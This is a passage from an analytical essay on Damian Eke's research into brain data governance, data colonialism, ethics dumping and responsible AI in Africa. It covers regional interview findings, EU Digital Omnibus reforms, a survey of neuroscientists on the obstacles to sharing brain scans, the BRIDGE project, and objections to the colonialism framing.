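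| Latin America | 3 | Data integrity, legal basis, privacy | Poor quality of shared data |
| North America | 7 | Consent, accountability, data integrity, ownership, legal basis, privacy | Later uses that nobody can foresee |
| Europe | 4 | Fairness and transparency, privacy, non-discrimination | Safeguards that make data hard to use |
| Asia | 3 | Privacy, fairness and transparency, legal basis | Unclear definition of personal information |
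| Australia | 1 | None stood out | Misuse of data as a breach of human rights |

Privacy and the legal basis for using data came up in every region, but the interviewees had no common vocabulary for protecting privacy. Several North Americans spoke of "anonymisation", an African of "defacing", a Latin American of "coding" and the Australian of "blinding". These words can describe different protections, since defacing alters the scan and coding replaces the patient's name.

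The conflict between privacy and usability was a practical problem for the European participants. One said that collaborators asked for safeguards so complicated that the data would become almost impossible to use. Participants from the Americas complained of openly shared datasets that meet a journal's requirements but that nobody can reuse, so a team can give up some privacy and gain very little for science.

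A North American thought people could not fully understand what sharing their data might lead to, and wanted the law to limit what they can consent to. Ochang and colleagues suggest that the EU's data altruism rules might have addressed such worries. That seems optimistic, because a standard consent form makes sharing easier, but a donor still can't learn from it what someone will do with her scan in ten years.

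In the African interviews, researchers described problems that data protection law hardly addresses. One applied for ethics approval shortly before a strike closed the university, and nobody could process the application. The same researcher said that some institutions charge for approval. Another said that the stigma of brain disease makes data scarce, and that attempted suicide was a crime under a law then being changed. A journal rejected a third researcher's animal study within 24 hours. A strong data protection authority would have solved none of these problems, so better data laws alone would not be enough for African brain research.

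The table draws on three interviewees for Africa and one for Australia, so it is better read as a list of problems than as a ranking of regional values. Ochang and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that new themes stop appearing after about 12 interviews, but no region had that many. North America also had more than twice as many interviewees as Africa, so its concerns had more chances to be counted. The researchers accept that countries on the same continent may differ considerably.

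Ochang, Eke and Stahl had already published another analysis of the same interviews, *Towards an understanding of global brain data governance* (2023). It sorted the statements by ethical theory, under duties, consequences, virtues and social contracts (agreements that let people live together). For example, interviewees spoke of confidentiality as a duty, but also warned of the harm if someone identified a patient. One asked whether a man with Parkinson's disease is still the person who signed the consent form if a brain implant changes his brain chemistry over ten years.

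Interviewees also disagreed about how long to keep data. A European wanted to keep it for at least ten years so that others could reproduce the results, while a North American doubted that data older than ten years were much use. The analysis supports Eke and Stahl's view that different ethical theories can underlie the same practice, but the evidence is indirect. The interviewers had asked about principles and problems, so the team had to infer the theory, and a scientist who calls confidentiality a duty may value it only because it prevents harm.

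### The EU's plans to change its data laws

All six laws in Eke and Stahl's study were still in force in early December 2026, and the Data Act, the last to take effect, had applied since September 2025. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital rules. It would amend the GDPR, the Data Act and the ePrivacy Directive and repeal the Data Governance Act as a separate law, according to the law firm Arendt's *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus*. The firm does not list the Digital Markets Act or the Digital Services Act among the laws to be changed.

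The most disputed proposal would have narrowed the definition of personal data. White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that data that could identify someone would not necessarily have counted as personal. In the example of the Lagos scan, the company in Berlin might then have had no duties to the volunteer, because only the hospital could connect the scan to her name. The member states rejected this change in October 2026. They want to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation.

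The member states were more generous to AI developers. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that they would let companies with a "legitimate interest" train AI on personal data, even without pseudonymisation. People could object, but they would first have to find out that a company was using their data. The privacy group noyb called this "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026). Rudl expects the European Parliament to agree its own position in February 2027, after which it can negotiate with the member states.

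The Omnibus may also disappoint Eke and Stahl's hope that data policy would pay more attention to work. In November 2026, Muna Turki reported on netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* page that a European Trade Union Institute study had concluded that the Commission's proposals would weaken employees' data protection rights. Uber drivers, for instance, have used the GDPR's right of access to obtain their data and defend their rights as workers.

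## Extraction, consent and AI in Africa, 2023 to 2026

While studying European law with Stahl, Eke also edited two books about AI in Africa. In the first, *Responsible AI in Africa*, Eke, Wakunuma and Akintoye (2023) start from the fact that none of the 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines compared in a 2019 worldwide review came from Africa or addressed it specifically. By responsible AI they mean AI that obeys the law, behaves ethically and suits the society that uses it. In the second, *Trustworthy AI*, Eke, Wakunuma and colleagues (2025) ask what would lead Africans to trust AI, using the EU's seven requirements for trustworthy AI as a point of comparison.

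Eke's argument that responsible AI depends on data governance is spread across the chapters he co-wrote for both books, and no single chapter contains all of it.

### From data to responsible AI

A facial recognition program trained mostly on photographs of light-skinned people will make more mistakes with dark-skinned people. In a chapter of the 2023 book, Eke, Schmidt Chintu and Kutoma Wakunuma write that AI "is as good as the datasets and the algorithm that shaped it". They conclude that whoever owns the data has power over everyone who uses the system. They compare this to the Covid-19 vaccines, where the companies that owned the intellectual property controlled who could produce them.

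They argue that African data are either missing or leave the continent with little benefit to it. The two complaints mostly concern different data. Brain scans and other medical records from Africa are scarce in the collections that researchers use. Data from phones and online platforms are plentiful, but foreign companies hold them and earn the money from them. In the last chapter of the 2025 book, Wakunuma, George Ogoh, Simisola Akintoye and Eke write that this extraction "parallels historical resource extraction patterns that never benefited the locals".

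Consent should give people some control over this, but the same chapter says that companies collect the data "more often than not, without adequate informed consent". The chapter cites another scholar for this and gives no figures. It also says that too few Africans know their data rights and that governments have few means to supervise large technology companies. Suppose a woman taps "agree" on a loan app, doesn't know that she can object, and has no authority that would act on her complaint. Her consent then protects her very little.

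Eke, Chintu and Wakunuma ask whose values AI will follow, and they want developers to build African values such as solidarity and interconnectedness into it. The introduction to the 2025 book is more specific than Eke's earlier work about what this might change. In it, Eke and colleagues write that European rules stress individual privacy, whereas in Africa "collective privacy" will take precedence.

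The chapter does not define collective privacy, but a hypothetical example shows why it might matter. A company could train a diagnostic system on anonymous records from one village and reveal that the village has an unusually high rate of a stigmatised illness. Employers in the nearest town might then stop hiring anyone from the village, even though nobody could identify the patients. A law that recognised collective privacy could give the village a say before the training began, which the company would otherwise have little reason to offer. The law would have to settle who speaks for the village and what happens to a resident who disagrees, which the chapter does not discuss.

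This last step is the weakest, because rules on data are only one way for values to enter an AI system. Developers also decide what the system should aim for and how to test it, and buyers decide what to use it for. For example, the 2023 chapter praises a Ghanaian start-up for building facial recognition that works on Black faces. It also describes Huawei's facial recognition for the Kenyan police and mentions reports that Uganda's government bought similar technology to spy on its opponents. Software trained on African faces would recognise those opponents more reliably. Good data governance can make AI more accurate and fairer to the people in the data, but somebody still has to forbid harmful uses.

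### Which terms are Eke's

Eke gradually adopted the vocabulary of data colonialism. In 2023 he and his co-authors wrote that letting the Global North own the data behind Africa's AI "amounts to what many have described as 'data colonialism'", citing Couldry and Mejias. In their 2025 chapter, Eke and Wakunuma also credit the term to Couldry and Mejias. They take "algorithmic colonialism" from Birhane and "coloniality", meaning patterns of colonial power that outlast colonial rule, from the sociologist Aníbal Quijano. In a paper on brain data from the same month, Eke and his co-authors use "data colonialism" as an ordinary term for a danger, without attributing it to anyone.

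The main proposal in the 2025 chapter is that trustworthy AI in Africa must also meet a requirement of "decoloniality". The authors compare decolonisation to getting a stranger out of the house, and decoloniality to repairing the damage and making sure that the stranger can return only as a visitor. They turn the requirement into six questions for AI developers, including whether local people own the data, whether local workers get fair pay, and whether profits from local minerals are fairly shared. They suggest audits and certificates to check the answers, but admit that this could become a box-ticking exercise.

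"Data sovereignty" is one of their tests, and Eke's position on it seems to have changed. In 2022 he and his co-authors asked governments to give up "protectionist" national systems, but the chapter recommends systems that keep data "stored, processed, and owned in that country", which is very close to data localisation. The brain data paper, published in the same week as the chapter, treats localisation laws mainly as an obstacle to research. The chapter and the paper are compatible if a country keeps the original data and lets foreigners analyse them there, as the brain data paper recommends.

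### Devices that read the brain

Eke's most detailed account of how extraction might happen concerns neurotechnology, which is still rare in Africa. The term covers devices that record, influence or imitate the nervous system, including brain scanners, implants for Parkinson's disease and consumer headsets. In *Ethics and Governance of Neurotechnology in Africa*, Eke (2024) argues that African governments should learn from what went wrong with AI before these devices become common. The paper is a viewpoint article and contains no new data.

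He accepts that many governments have more urgent needs, such as sanitation and food. But the burden of brain disease in Africa is growing, and cheap portable devices could help with diagnosis where specialists are scarce. He also thinks the technology will arrive whether or not governments prepare for it. He cites a UNESCO report that counted about 1,400 neurotechnology companies, half of them in the United States, 35 per cent in Europe and the United Kingdom, and the rest in Asia.

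According to Eke, the trouble with AI began when its developers and ethicists relied on European and American ideas and ignored African ones. Following the South African philosopher Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, he calls this epistemic injustice, which means unfairly disregarding people as sources of knowledge. Companies and public bodies then responded to the risks of AI with many ethical principles, most of them too vague to change what engineers did. Large technology companies paid for much of the research on AI ethics and could influence its agenda. Most African countries still had no strong rules when AI spread, and few people outside government and universities had a say in the rules under discussion.

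Some of these mistakes are already visible in neurotechnology. Many electroencephalography (EEG) devices do not suit Black hair because their designers did not consider it. Privacy is a newer problem. Eke cites a study in which researchers used brain scans and an AI language model to produce text of what participants were imagining. More than 30 African countries had data protection laws when he wrote, but he doubts that these laws can deal with devices that infer speech or emotion from brain activity.

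One of his lessons is less convincing. He warns that people may come to see brain devices as human, "particularly in Africa", because religion there already gives human traits to objects. He offers no evidence that Africans are more likely to make this mistake, and the claim fits badly with his own warning against treating African societies as alike.

### How ethics dumping works

The paper's most serious warning is about ethics dumping. The term comes from research ethics, where the EU-funded TRUST project developed guidance against the practice. *Ethics dumping in artificial intelligence* (2024) reports that the project traced the idea to "dumping" in international trade, a form of predatory pricing. Typical cases are drug trials in countries with weak supervision, where local people bear the risks and may never get the drug.

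A company might, for example, want to test a brain-monitoring headset that detects when workers lose concentration. An ethics committee at home would demand safeguards that delay the test by a year, so the company runs the test in a country where no committee has to approve it. It pays the volunteers a small fee and takes the recordings home to train its software. It then sells the headset in richer countries, and it may have broken no law in any of them or in the country where it ran the test.

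Eke gives two examples from AI. In the first, researchers and large companies collect health data in developing countries to avoid stricter rules at home, which other writers call "health data colonialism". The second is OpenAI's use of African workers to label data, which critics have called "unethical outsourcing". The health data example is a clear case of ethics dumping, but the labelling example fits less well, because paying lower wages abroad is common in many industries and may be exploitative without being a way to avoid research rules.

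Eke describes only what companies might do with neurotechnology. The 2025 brain data paper offers some evidence about research more generally, citing a finding that ethics dumping is a major challenge for research ethics committees in Kenya.

Eke's remedy is mainly legal, and he thinks revising data protection law may be the most pragmatic way to deal with the immediate risks. A country with a data protection act and authority could add brain recordings to the data that need special protection, which would be much quicker than changing its constitution. Chile has amended its constitution to protect mental privacy and free will, and some scholars want new human rights of this kind, called neurorights. Eke says his paper "certainly does not make a case for neuroright laws".

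But data protection law covers less of what can go wrong with devices that act on the brain. If a headset stimulates a user's brain and leaves him anxious, the harm does not come from anyone's handling of his data. Eke mentions that such devices can alter brain activity as well as record it, so his approach would also need safety rules. It also depends on the authorities, many of which lack money and independence.

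To avoid the mistakes he describes, he also recommends that African experts and the public help shape the devices and the rules, that research on ethics be free of company influence, and that Africans own FAIR datasets that developers can use. His concern about company influence seems justified, given that Nigeria's data protection commission has since begun a training and research programme with Meta's support. He also complained that little had been written on the subject in Africa. Oyeniji, Wakunuma and Owoseni (2025) have since reviewed that literature in *Charting neuroethics discourse in Africa* and found that research on genes and the brain had largely shaped it.

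### What stops African researchers from sharing brain data

Eke's argument implies that better governance would do much to bring African data into AI. *FAIR African brain data* (Wogu, Ogoh and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote with researchers in Nigeria, Britain and the United States, partly tests this. The team first tried to collect brain scans in Nigeria and recorded the obstacles they met. They then sent an online questionnaire to neuroscientists through African research networks and social media to see whether others had similar problems.

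The survey received 59 replies from 18 countries, 44 from men and 15 from women. Twenty-five respondents were students, 20 were early-career researchers and four were senior. The table shows which kind of obstacle respondents considered most critical. The numbers of people are calculated from the published percentages.

| Obstacle | Respondents | Share | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|---|
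| Technical | 20 | 33.9% | Too few scanners suitable for research |
| Economic | 20 | 33.9% | No grants for collecting data |
| Socio-cultural | 6 | 10.2% | Mistrust of outsiders who want data |
| Ethical and legal | 4 | 6.8% | Slow and unclear ethics approval |
| Don't know | 9 | 15.3% | |

The team's own experience shows why equipment mattered so much. Wogu and colleagues report that Africa had only one magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner reserved for research, in Cape Town. Two of the team's three Nigerian sites had scanners with a field strength of 1.5 tesla and the third had a 0.3 tesla scanner, whereas research in rich countries normally uses 3 or 7 tesla. Some centres deleted scans because they had nowhere to store them. Internet connections were too slow to transfer the files, so the researchers carried them away on CDs. Software for removing faces from scans failed on the Nigerian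 images, so the researchers had to remove the faces by hand. An AI tool meant to turn ordinary hospital scans into research-quality ones also failed. The researchers paid for the data collection themselves.

These results count against the claim that governance must come first, if "first" means before spending on anything else. A clinic without a scanner has no scans to govern. Wogu and colleagues similarly write that if nobody generates data, "there will be nothing to share".

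The survey results count less against the weaker claim that responsible AI is impossible without data governance. The survey covered what researchers think hinders data sharing, not what would make it acceptable to patients. Researchers who have never had a dataset to share may not have met the legal problems yet. Each respondent apparently chose only one category, so the results do not show how many would have ranked ethics and law second. The two lowest categories differ by only two people.

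Many of the "technical" problems are also governance problems by Eke's broad definition. A hospital that deletes its scans or saves them in an unusable format needs a policy on what to keep as well as storage space. Some of the ethical and legal obstacles came from bad governance rather than a lack of it. For example, several diagnostic centres asked the team for money to approve the study, although a university ethics committee had already approved it.

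Consent is the best reason to address governance early. Wogu and colleagues found that researchers often obtain consent for a study but not for sharing the data afterwards. One respondent knew of a data regulation but not what it meant for brain data. If a hospital collects 1,000 scans with consent forms that do not mention reuse, it may have to find all 1,000 patients again before it can share the scans. Including reuse on the form from the start would cost almost nothing.

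The authors acknowledge that 59 replies cannot represent neuroscience across Africa. People who belong to data-sharing networks and answer a survey about sharing probably favour it more than their colleagues do.

### BRIDGE

The Brain Research International Data Governance & Exchange (BRIDGE), a Wellcome-funded project on brain and mental health data, tries to solve the governance side of the problem in Africa, South America, Europe and North America. Eke, one of its investigators, says in De Montfort University's *New project to advance responsible sharing of brain data* that its long-term goal is a lasting global consortium that would "develop, test and operationalise" governance frameworks. The consortium would continue the programme of his 2022 *Neuron* paper.

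BRIDGE has appointed ambassadors in each region for technology, law and ethics, and for people who have brain conditions. In The Transmitter's *Sharing Africa's brain data*, the neuroscientist Amadi Ihunwo, another BRIDGE investigator, describes how BRIDGE wants to handle consent. In some African communities, decisions about mental health data involve the community as well as the patient, and he thinks a framework should recognise this where it is the custom. He also wants African researchers to take part from the beginning, because data used to leave the continent without them.

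Communal consent would put into practice the collective values that Eke's earlier work left vague. It could also pressure people who want to refuse. If village elders agree to a study of depression, a young woman who has hidden her illness from her family may find it hard to stay out. A framework could avoid this by requiring both her consent and the community's, so that either she or the community could stop the use of her scan.

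The interview took place after a workshop in Marrakesh, apparently in 2025. BRIDGE was then in the second year of a three-year plan, so it would end in 2026 or soon after. It was still gathering evidence from the four regions. It had no money of its own for data storage or other hardware, but it could train young African scientists through Eke's African Brain Data Science Academy and a free analysis platform in Texas.

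BRIDGE can therefore do little about the obstacles that most of the 59 researchers put first. Its funding comes from a British charity, and its principal investigator works at the University of Texas at Austin. Wogu and colleagues had warned that overseas funders often decide Africa's research priorities. African members can influence the framework, but they would have more power over it if African governments also paid for the archives.

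### Objections to the data colonialism thesis

In his foreword to the 2025 book, Stahl raises the possibility that Africans lose more from too little data sharing than from extraction. A system for detecting disease may fail in Africa if it is trained only on data from European patients. The Transmitter cites a review which found that people of African descent make up, on average, less than 5 per cent of participants in research on brain disorders. A strict rule against exporting scans could keep that share low for years.

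Eke's best answer is that data can be shared without being given away. Wogu and colleagues recommend research environments in which outsiders analyse African data without downloading them. The hospital in Lagos could keep its volunteer's scan and let the company in Berlin run its software there, on terms that include a share of any profit. This needs reliable servers and skilled staff, so funding is again a problem. Until they exist, a hospital may have to choose between sharing on poor terms and not sharing at all. For a rare disease with no treatment, sharing on poor terms could still be better for patients.

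Another objection is that "African values" are too diverse to guide a law or a machine. In his foreword to the 2023 book, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh writes that African ethics "is not one thing" and mentions estimates of 1,500 to 2,000 languages on the continent. Eke and his co-authors agree that African societies differ but maintain that many share a communal outlook. Their evidence in the 2025 book includes a list of words for trust in several African languages, with meanings such as dependence, hope and confidence. The list is weak evidence, because English speakers also use "trust" to mean reliance and confidence.

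Their argument is better on procedure, because a developer who has to ask each community what it wants does not need a list of values for the whole continent. Several of the six questions in the 2025 chapter take this approach, as does Ihunwo's proposal to recognise communal consent only where people practise it.

The comparison with colonialism may mislead. Colonial powers took land and labour by force, whereas most people install an app voluntarily. A hospital that sends a copy of a scan to Berlin also keeps the original, while cobalt shipped from a Congolese mine is gone. The comparison can also draw attention away from African governments that misuse data, as in the reports about Uganda. Coeckelbergh thinks talk of colonialism and exploitation contains some truth but gives a one-sided picture of a continent where people also develop AI. The 2023 chapter supports his view with dozens of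 examples, such as Cameroonian software that detects crop diseases, although it often relies on the companies' own websites.

Eke and his co-authors can reply that they are writing about coloniality, which does not require conquest. They also say that large foreign technology companies influence, sponsor or control most of the systems in their list. And being able to copy data does not make the gains equal. Vaccine recipes can be copied too, but during the pandemic this did not help countries that had no right to use them. Similarly, the Lagos hospital may keep its scan and still have to buy the software that the scan helped to train.

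The reply works best for cases like this, where one side controls the computers, the patents and the terms. It is less persuasive when applied to every transfer of data out of Africa. If a Kenyan university sends scans to a partner abroad under an agreement it helped to write, and gets joint authorship and free use of the results, calling the transfer "colonial" adds nothing to an account of who gained what.
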